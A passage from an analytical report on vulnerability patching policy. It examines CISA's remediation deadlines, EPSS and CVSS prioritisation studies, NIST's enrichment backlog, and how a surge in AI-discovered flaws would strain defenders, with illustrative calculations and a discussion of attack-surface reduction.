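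Butera and Spring justified the directive by citing the best-known figures on patching speed, which come from Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA KEV that affected them, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. That median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing, since about three-quarters were still open, so the typical flaw stayed open for longer than 43 days.

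These figures cover organisations in general, most of which had no legal duty to follow CISA's deadlines, so they don't test BOD 22-01. But they show that publishing a list of attacked flaws isn't enough to get those flaws fixed quickly.

Part of the slowdown comes from the growing number of flaws. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* analyses more than a billion records of CISA KEV flaws at 10,000 organisations over four years. The volume of critical flaws grew to 6.5 times its earlier level, and a larger share remained open after 7 days and after 30 days. Organisations may still have fixed far more flaws than before, because a slightly smaller share of 6.5 times as many flaws is a much larger number.

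Qualys also followed 52 well-known flaws that attackers had used, and found that organisations fixed 88% of them more slowly than attackers exploited them. But attackers had an attack ready for half of the 52 before the flaw was public, and no deadline could have helped with those. Organisations could have patched the other 26 or so in time, but were too slow on about 20. Qualys chose prominent cases and sells tools for faster patching, so the share fixed too slowly is probably higher than for exploited flaws in general.

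The average also hides large differences between kinds of machine. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* gives a half-life for flaws, the time it takes organisations to fix half of them. It is 36 days for Windows systems and 369 days for network appliances such as firewalls. If flaws disappear at a steady rate, the share still open after t days is 0.5 raised to the power t ÷ half-life:

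| Still open after | Windows systems | Network appliances |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 94% | 99% |
| 14 days | 76% | 97% |
| 60 days | 31% | 89% |

Organisations patch firewalls most slowly, but firewalls often face the internet, so they are the machines most likely to fall under the three-day deadline. The half-lives include flaws that nobody was in a hurry to fix, so a team could patch a few urgent ones much faster. Still, an agency can't meet a three-day deadline by speeding up its usual routine a little.

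### A test of a combined rule

CISA's table is one way to combine public signals. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) proposes and tests another, a two-step rule. A flaw passes the first step if it is in CISA KEV or has an EPSS score of at least 0.088. It passes the second if its CVSS score is 7.0 or higher.

The researchers applied the rule to 28,377 CVEs published between April 2022 and April 2023. They searched security companies' public reports for evidence of attacks and found it for 90 of the CVEs. In this table, the numbers of flaws selected by CISA KEV and by EPSS alone are calculated from the published percentages.

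| Rule | Flaws selected | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7.0 or higher | 16,182 | 57% | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| In CISA KEV | about 105 | 0.4% | 86.7% | 74.3% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or higher | about 900 | 3.2% | 48.9% | 4.9% |
| Combined rule | about 850 | 3.0% | 85.6% | 9.1% |

The paper emphasises that the combined rule is 18 times as efficient as CVSS and cuts urgent work by about 95%. Both claims are correct, but CISA KEV alone caught 78 of the 90 attacked flaws with about 105 patches, while the combined rule caught 77 with about 850. EPSS added seven attacked flaws that weren't in CISA KEV, but the CVSS step then removed eight.

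Adding EPSS to CISA KEV identified seven more attacked flaws than using CISA KEV by itself. Shimizu and Hashimoto also write that combining the two signals identified 48 attacked flaws that neither found individually, but only CISA KEV found 41 of those and only EPSS found the other seven.

The test can't show how any of the rules would have worked in advance, because the researchers used the EPSS scores and the CISA KEV catalog as they stood on 30 April 2023. That was the last day of the period, when many of the attacks had already happened. The catalog also had an advantage because CISA and the security companies probably learned of many attacks from each other. Its coverage was far lower in Jacobs and colleagues' test against sensor data.

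The test is most useful as a warning against using severity as a filter. All eight flaws that the CVSS step removed were under attack, and the researchers thought two of them should not have been dropped. CISA's table avoids this mistake, since partial control can lengthen the deadline for a listed flaw but never beyond 14 days. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of CISA's table.

### A late list and unknown machines

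The table relies on a catalog that misses many attacked flaws and adds others late. This matters less on exposed machines, where an unlisted flaw still has a three-day deadline if attackers can automate the attack and gain total control, and a 14-day deadline if only one of those is true.

The objection is much stronger for internal machines, because only a listing can bring their deadline below 60 days. Suppose a flaw in a document reader lets an attacker take over a laptop when someone opens a malicious file. The laptop isn't exposed, because strangers can't connect to it directly, and CISA would probably judge that attackers can't automate the attack, because a person has to open the file. Taken literally, the table lets an agency leave the flaw until the laptop's next major upgrade, although criminals often break into offices this way. Automatic updates will fix many such programs anyway,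 but an agency shouldn't take "next upgrade" to mean that a flaw is harmless.

Thorsten Rosendahl of Cisco Talos argues for adding EPSS as a signal, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”*. EPSS gives early warning of only a minority of the flaws that CISA later lists, but shortening the deadline for the highest-scoring internal flaws from 60 days to 14 would add little work. CISA has said it will review the directive and update its guidance.

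To use the table, an agency also has to know which machines it has and which of them can be reached from the internet. The directive therefore requires agencies to identify and tag their exposed machines, let CISA scan them from outside, and confirm their lists of internet addresses every quarter. The scans should find many forgotten servers, though a machine connected to the internet by mistake could go unrecorded for weeks. An agency that isn't sure whether a machine is exposed can treat it as exposed, though it may then patch some machines sooner than necessary.

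None of this helps with a CVE that has no product name for the scanner to match, because the agency won't know to look it up in the table.

### Whether three days is realistic

CISA justifies the three-day deadline by arguing that few flaws will fall under it. At one large agency it analysed, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. At those rates, an agency with 100,000 open flaws, counting a CVE once for each machine it affects, would have to fix 1,000 within three days and could leave 60,000 until the next upgrade. The other 39,000 would be due in 14 or 60 days. Butera said that CISA had discussed the deadlines with several agencies beforehand, and that deferring low-risk flaws should free up time for urgent ones.

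Older data suggest that organisations have time to free up. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2* studied more than 500 organisations and found that they had fixed 70% of the flaws with known exploits. But more than 80% of the flaws they fixed had no known exploit and were probably less urgent.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA and now works for the security company runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. His view is compatible with CISA's 1% estimate, because 1% of a large agency's flaws could still mean a new three-day deadline most weeks. The estimate also comes from a single agency and predates the steepest part of the 2026 rise in CVEs.

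Checking for intruders may be harder than patching, because installing an update on 500 laptops is largely automatic, while searching for traces of an attacker takes skilled people, who are scarce. Tenable points out that most exploited flaws give an attacker total control, so agencies should expect to do these checks routinely.

Agencies can usually extend a server's patch deadline by taking it off the internet. For the invented file-sharing flaw, the deadline goes from three days to 60 if CISA hasn't listed the flaw. Once CISA lists it, disconnecting the server from the internet doesn't change the deadline, because attackers already inside the network could still automate the attack. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) adds that most high-risk flaws are on less important office computers, where automatic patching is easiest. Automating those patches leaves people more time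 for the servers and firewalls.

### Patches that break things

Fast patching can take systems offline. On 17 November 2026, an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified communication went down. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the outage on patches for the PHP flaws, which AI had helped to find. Clayton said that some systems did "not come back up" afterwards. The NSA said only that the network had failed during scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts could be true, since routine maintenance often includes patching.

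The new directive doesn't cover national security systems, so it can't be blamed for the outage. The outage instead suggests that pressure to patch quickly is widespread, with or without a CISA deadline. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a *Washington Sun* report, based on three unnamed people, that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes caused several outages that week.

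The evidence on the other outages is weaker. Microsoft traced its failure on 11 November partly to a defect in a network fix that it had started installing in the summer. It didn't say whether the fix was for security. The defect went unnoticed for months, so a few more days of testing would probably not have caught it. The government said it had no indication that the outages were connected.

Former security officials nonetheless share the concern about haste, according to *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Whether patching without testing is worthwhile depends on the machine. Suppose that skipping tests raises the chance of an outage by two percentage points, while waiting to test raises the chance of a break-in by one point on an exposed server and by 0.01 points on an internal one. Patching at once is then worthwhile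 on the exposed server if a break-in would do more than twice as much damage as an outage, and on the internal server only if it would do more than 200 times as much.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of the real ones, but the calculation shows why a rule should set short deadlines for only some patches. If CISA's 1% estimate holds elsewhere, agencies will have more time to test most patches than they would if they had to rush a patch for every Critical flaw. The danger is greatest when many urgent patches arrive together, as they did in October and November. Three days is enough time to try a patch on a few machines before installing it everywhere, but a team with dozens of urgent patches may skip that step.

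## What ten times the volume would do, by calculation

Anthropic advised defenders to plan for ten times as many flaws. The calculations below illustrate some of the consequences if that happens. They are not forecasts, because they hold fixed several things that would change in practice.

### A queue that only grows

NIST's analysts enriched about 42,000 CVEs in 2025, their best year. If they kept up that rate while CNAs published 100,000 CVEs a year, 58,000 of them, or 58%, would have no NIST data at the end of the first year. The backlog would grow by another 58,000 each year that both rates stayed the same. At ten times the 2025 volume, about 478,000 CVEs a year, the analysts would leave 91% without enrichment.

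The assumed volume is already out of date, since the 2026 total passed 100,000 in November. The assumed capacity may be too low, because NIST no longer routinely duplicates severity scores and so should need less time per record.

The number of records that reach NIST also depends on how vendors group flaws into CVEs. Mozilla used to group the memory errors its own staff found under a single CVE. According to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026), Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each one because it expects the CVE numbering rules to change. This adds records to NIST's queue even if the number of flaws in Firefox stays the same.

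The order of the queue affects only which CVEs wait. If the analysts take the oldest first, a CVE published at the end of the first year waits about 17 months, and one published a year later waits 33. If they take the newest first, 42% get data quickly and the rest never do.

The order of the queue matters a great deal for the flaws that attackers use. Suppose attackers use 1,400 of the 100,000, and that an analyst who reaches one of these does so before the attack, unless the attack moved it up the queue.

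| How the analysts choose | Exploited flaws enriched before the attack | Enriched after it | Not enriched that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 588 | 0 | 812 |
| Known attacks first, then at random | about 580 | about 820 | 0 |
| At random within a priority class of 62,000 CVEs that holds 90% of the exploited flaws | about 850 | 0 | about 550 |
| With perfect foresight | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |

The priority class is 62% of CVEs, the share that NIST selected in the first two months of its policy, and the 90% is an invented figure. Choosing from this class works better than choosing at random, but the class is larger than the analysts can handle, so the backlog would grow by 20,000 priority CVEs a year. To prevent that, NIST would have to keep the class below 42% of CVEs, or below 9% at ten times the 2025 volume.

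A backlog also remains after capacity catches up with arrivals. If, after the first year, NIST raised its capacity to 110,000 a year while arrivals stayed at 100,000, it would need almost six years to clear the backlog of 58,000.

### More patches for each attack prevented

Defenders who choose what to patch face a different problem, because their rules become less efficient as the share of flaws that are exploited falls. One example is a rule that catches 75% of exploited flaws by flagging 6% of all flaws, roughly what Empirical Security reported for EPSS version 4. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws, which fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, is close enough to that share for an illustration.

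0.75 × 0.027 ÷ 0.06 = 34%

0.75 × 0.014 ÷ 0.06 = 17.5%

The next table applies the same rule to hypothetical totals, assuming that its coverage stays the same and that the team can always patch 6% of the flaws.

| | Starting point | Volume nearly doubles, attacks don't grow | Volume grows tenfold, attacks don't grow | Volume and attacks both grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 50,000 | 96,400 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
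| Exploited | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,350 | 13,500 |
| Selected | 3,000 | 5,784 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Exploited and selected | about 1,010 | about 1,010 | about 1,010 | about 10,100 |
| Exploited and missed | about 340 | about 340 | about 340 | about 3,400 |
| Efficiency | 34% | 17.5% | 3.4% | 34% |

Efficiency alone can mislead a manager about the team's safety. If attacks don't grow, lower efficiency takes up more of the team's time, but the rule misses the same 340 flaws however many are published. If attacks grow as fast as publication, efficiency stays at 34% while the number of missed flaws rises tenfold.

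In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) expect the share of published vulnerabilities that are exploited to keep falling. They compare an estimate of 2.6% for 2019 with another of about 6%, and attribute the gap mostly to when the studies were done, since the number of vulnerabilities published grows while the number exploited stays fairly static. VulnCheck's figures for early 2026 fit that view, but Google's fit it less well because its count of exploited vulnerabilities grew almost as fast as the number published.

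### Ten times the flaws and the same staff

Few teams can patch ten times as much, so holding the number of patches constant is more realistic. In the 2025 group of 38,368 CVEs that Martinuz and Ceravolo used to test EPSS, CISA later listed 40 as exploited. The top 10% by EPSS score included 20 of the 40, the top 5% included 16 and the top 1% included 8.

A team that can handle 3,837 flaws could cover 10% of the 2025 group, but only 1% if the volume rose tenfold. The number of exploited flaws it would then catch depends on how the new flaws score and whether attackers use them.

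| Ten times the volume, 3,837 flaws handled | Exploited | Caught | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| For comparison, the actual 2025 volume | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| New flaws score like old ones, and attackers use them as often | 400 | about 80 | 20% |
| New flaws score like old ones, but attackers ignore them | 40 | about 8 | 20% |
| New flaws all score below the exploited ones, and attackers ignore them | 40 | 20 | 50% |
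| New flaws all score below the exploited ones, but attackers use them as often as old ones | 400 | 20 | 5% |

Low scores for the new flaws are therefore good news only if the scores are accurate. If attackers exploit these flaws as often as the old ones, the team still catches 20 exploited flaws but misses 380.

If only some of the new flaws scored like the old ones, the result would fall in between. For example, if attackers ignored the new flaws, and one in nine scored like the old ones while the rest scored low, the team would in effect be choosing among twice as many flaws as before. It could handle 5% of those and would cover about 40% of the exploited flaws.

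The coverage figures come from only 40 flaws, so the true coverage at 1% could plausibly be from 10% to 35%. The early 2026 group adds little evidence because it had only 11 later-listed flaws, of which EPSS selected three at 10% and two at 1%.

Coverage under CVSS ranking starts lower and falls about as steeply. If the team chose at random among flaws tied at 9.8, its coverage would drop from about 22% to about 8%.

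Two kinds of public data could show which case applies. FIRST's archive records every CVE's EPSS score each day, so anyone can count how many CVEs reach a given score within 30 days of publication. If that number rises in proportion to total publication, the new flaws score like the old ones. If it stays flat, they score low. The comparison has to use a single version of EPSS, so it should include only CVEs published since version 5 arrived in June 2026. Finding out whether attackers use the low-scoring flaws takes longer. With Martinuz and Ceravolo's method, the result for CVEs published in November 2026 would not be complete until late June 2027.

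The early signs conflict. Very few of the Critical CVEs from the first half of 2026 reached a high EPSS score, which suggests that most new flaws score low. But Google found that flaws probably discovered by AI allowed remote code execution more often than other flaws, which should attract attackers.

AI could also disrupt the scores by writing attack code. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), OpenAI's model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and built 948 working attacks that give an ordinary user greater control of a machine. Public attack code was the strongest group of inputs in EPSS version 3. If people published such code for hundreds of flaws that nobody planned to exploit, it would be much less useful for predicting attacks.

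### Whether the flaws run out

A longer queue might be worth having if each fix made software noticeably safer. In a 2014 speech, Dan Geer, then chief information security officer at In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, took up Bruce Schneier's question of whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* (Geer, 2014) reproduces the passage. Geer argued that fixing one flaw matters if a program has only six, because it removes a sixth of the weak points, but fixing one of 6,000 makes no detectable difference.

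Geer thought software vulnerabilities were scarce enough for the US government to buy up the market. It could offer ten times any rival's price for each one and then publish it, which would make other countries' secret stockpiles worthless. He warned that machine-written software might change his answer, but he couldn't say in which direction.

After AI found 271 flaws in Firefox, Mozilla argued in *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could finally find them all. Attackers had the advantage because they could spend months of expert work finding one flaw, while defenders had to find every one. Making flaws easier to find removes most of that advantage. Mozilla added that it had seen no flaw an elite human researcher couldn't have found, because people designed Firefox in modules they can understand.

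Schneier (2026) agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, as long as defenders can write the patches and get them to users quickly.

Jonathan Spring, the first author of the SSVC paper, reached the opposite conclusion in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023). The paper starts from the halting problem, Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A procedure that could label every state of any program as secure or insecure would have to determine which states the program can reach, and therefore whether it stops. No procedure can do that in general, so none can list all the vulnerabilities in every program.

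Spring argues that the limited memory of real computers makes no practical difference. A program that uses 3.5 gigabytes has about 10^8,400,000,000 possible states. Even if a verification tool could reduce each kilobyte to one proven statement, about 10^1,000,000 combinations would remain. No one could complete a search of even 10^77 combinations.

This argument is stronger against a guarantee that no flaws are left than against Mozilla's hope. It shows that no general method can prove a program has no flaws, but a program with an enormous number of states may still contain only a few flaws. Spring accepts that tools can rule out particular kinds of mistake in particular programs, and he leaves open whether defenders can make the next flaw cost an attacker more than it is worth.

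Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos wrote a 622-line program that, in principle, contains infinitely many vulnerabilities. Each run adds a new module with five flaws, so the program has 11 + 5k flaws after k runs. About 20,000 runs would produce as many flaws as CNAs published in most of 2026. The pair consider the debate settled, but a program built to generate flaws doesn't show whether Firefox has 300 or 300,000. The program is better evidence that a vulnerability count means little on its own.

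Studies of real software are more useful, though they disagree. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos summarise work by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter on the operating system OpenBSD over 7.5 years. Reports of flaws that had been there from the start became less frequent, which suggests that the supply was shrinking. But the median flaw survived for at least 2.6 years, and new code kept adding more. Eric Rescorla's study of two web servers found a roughly constant rate of discovery, as one would expect if the supply were too large to run down.

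AI hasn't yet exhausted Firefox's flaws. Six months after the 271 fixes, TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) ("Firefox 159 fixes 167 security flaws discovered with OpenAI's AI") reported 167 more. OpenAI counts 81 previously undisclosed flaws found by GPT-6 Cyber, according to EconoTimes. The new fixes show that Mozilla hadn't found nearly everything in April, but they don't show that the supply is endless. A different model may find different flaws, and Firefox's code has changed since. Releases have also come more often since September, so the fall from 271 to 167 fixes per release doesn't mean discovery is slowing.

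A better test would be to freeze one version of a program, run the same model on it repeatedly with the same budget, and count the new flaws found in each run. A newer model could then search the same code. If the count fell towards zero and the newer model found little more, Mozilla's view would look right for that program.

### When fixing a flaw helps

Rescorla argued in 2005 that fixing a flaw no attacker would have found may do harm, because attackers can use the patch to locate it. The strength of this argument depends on rediscovery, the chance that somebody else finds the same flaw independently.

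| Study | Flaws | Found more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment, 2005 | Microsoft bulletins, 2002 to 2004 | just under 8% |
| RAND, 2017 | Unpublished flaws held by a private group | 5.7% within a year |
| Herr and colleagues, 2017 | Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL | 12.7% |
| Atefi and colleagues, 2023 | Chromium, released versions | 8.6% |
| Atefi and colleagues, 2023 | Firefox, released versions | 9.3% |

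The Ozment figure comes from the review of earlier work in *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), and the RAND figure comes from Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*.

*Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) points out that the time allowed for rediscovery explains part of the difference. A 5.7% yearly chance of rediscovery adds up to about 33% over the 6.9 years that RAND's flaws survived on average, but the chance within 90 days was under 1%. By contrast, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month, probably because many people search popular products at the same time.

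Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues concluded in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) that bug hunting makes flaws harder for attackers to find. In Chromium, 1,297 outsiders reported flaws in released versions and 198 in development versions, but the rediscovery rate was only about twice as high in released versions, so the flaws remaining there seem harder to find. But attackers look for somewhat different flaws from bug hunters, so a rate measured among bug hunters is only a rough guide to what attackers would find.

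AI appears to be raising the rate of rediscovery. Bagnall (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are now reported more than once. Lang (2026), of Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws before the agreed publication date. These are impressions from two developers, and duplicate reports of a bug are not quite the same as independent discoveries by attackers. But if defenders with similar tools find the same flaws, attackers with those tools probably will too, which makes fixing them more valuable.

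AI also makes it easier to work out from a patch how to attack older versions of the software. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* ("The Firefox patch now shows hackers how to break old versions"), reports that Mozilla saw signs that GLM 5.3, a Chinese AI model, could do this.

Let r be the chance that attackers would find and use an unfixed flaw, in which case every machine is at risk. Let x be the chance that they build an attack from the patch, and u the share of machines still without the patch when they do. Fixing the flaw helps if r is greater than x × u. The numbers below are invented, except the 33%, which comes from Bagnall's estimate.

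| Situation | Risk without a fix (r) | Risk with a fix (x × u) |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10% | 20% × 30% = 6% |
| AI helps only with reading patches | 10% | 60% × 30% = 18% |
| AI helps with finding flaws too | 33% | 60% × 30% = 18% |
| The same, with faster installation | 33% | 60% × 10% = 6% |

Fixing is better in every row except the second. Installing patches faster cuts the risk with a fix by two-thirds, which supports the condition Schneier attached to his optimism.

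### Why cheap repair isn't enough

AI can write patches as well as find flaws, and OpenAI supplied suggested fixes with its 81 Firefox findings, according to EconoTimes. But repair still takes people's time. Security fixes took up 27% of Firefox engineering, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* ("AI finds far more bugs and nearly 30% of the Firefox team's effort goes on patching").

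Even if vendors could write patches with no effort, the backlog would move to their customers, who have to install them. The average number of known but unpatched flaws on a machine equals the rate at which fixes arrive times the average time taken to install them. If vendors fix one flaw a day in a server's programs and the owner takes 43 days to install each patch, the server has 43 such flaws at any time. At ten fixes a day it has 430, and the owner would have to install patches within about four days to get back to 43.

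This calculation treats each fix as a separate job, which is wrong for software that updates itself. Firefox users received all 271 fixes in one update and didn't need to rank them. Bagnall notes that some engineers at his company seem to work full-time on planning upgrades of OpenStack, a cloud platform, while their own workstations update curl automatically. Tenfold growth would hardly affect the workstations, but it could overwhelm the people who run the platform.

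An article on the O'Reilly site warns that faster repair can also produce "churn, breakage and wasted effort" if the tools that find flaws don't identify which ones matter. It proposes training a separate prediction model for each organisation on its own records of machines, defences and past attacks. That would address the main weakness of EPSS, which has no information about local conditions. But the model would still rank only known flaws, and an attacker may use an unpublished one.

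### Fewer things to attack

Taking a server off the internet protects it from direct attacks on any of its flaws, including those nobody has found. It doesn't require a CVE number, a product name or a score, so it works just as well when NIST is years behind.

Suppose a company has 40 servers exposed to the internet, and attackers have a 1% chance each month of breaking into any given one through an unpatched flaw. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one break-in in a month is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

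| Monthly chance for each server | 40 exposed servers | 10 exposed servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 10% |
| 2%, because attackers have more flaws to use | 55% | 18% |

A company that cuts its exposed servers from 40 to 10 is safer even if each remaining server becomes twice as likely to be compromised. Better ranking of known flaws can also lower that likelihood, but only as far as it identifies the right ones in time.

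Spring similarly recommends that defenders assume their systems contain unknown flaws, patch quickly, and divide networks into segments so that one break-in doesn't spread. Firefox already has several layers of protection, such as running each website in a separate, restricted process. Willison notes that these layers blocked many of the AI's attempts to attack the browser.

Vendors can also remove whole classes of flaws. The programming language Rust prevents many common memory errors, though Mozilla says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of older code. Spring describes a more radical approach, writing programs in deliberately limited languages that make them easier to verify. Researchers used such languages in software for a prototype Boeing helicopter, but few ordinary developers have adopted them.

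Removing software also helps when a team's capacity is fixed. If a company uninstalls programs that account for half of its flaws, a team that could handle 1% of the flaws can handle 2% of those that remain. But a public website has to stay reachable, the gateways that shield other servers are exposed to the internet, and staff have to open documents from strangers, so defenders will still have to rank the flaws in the software they keep.
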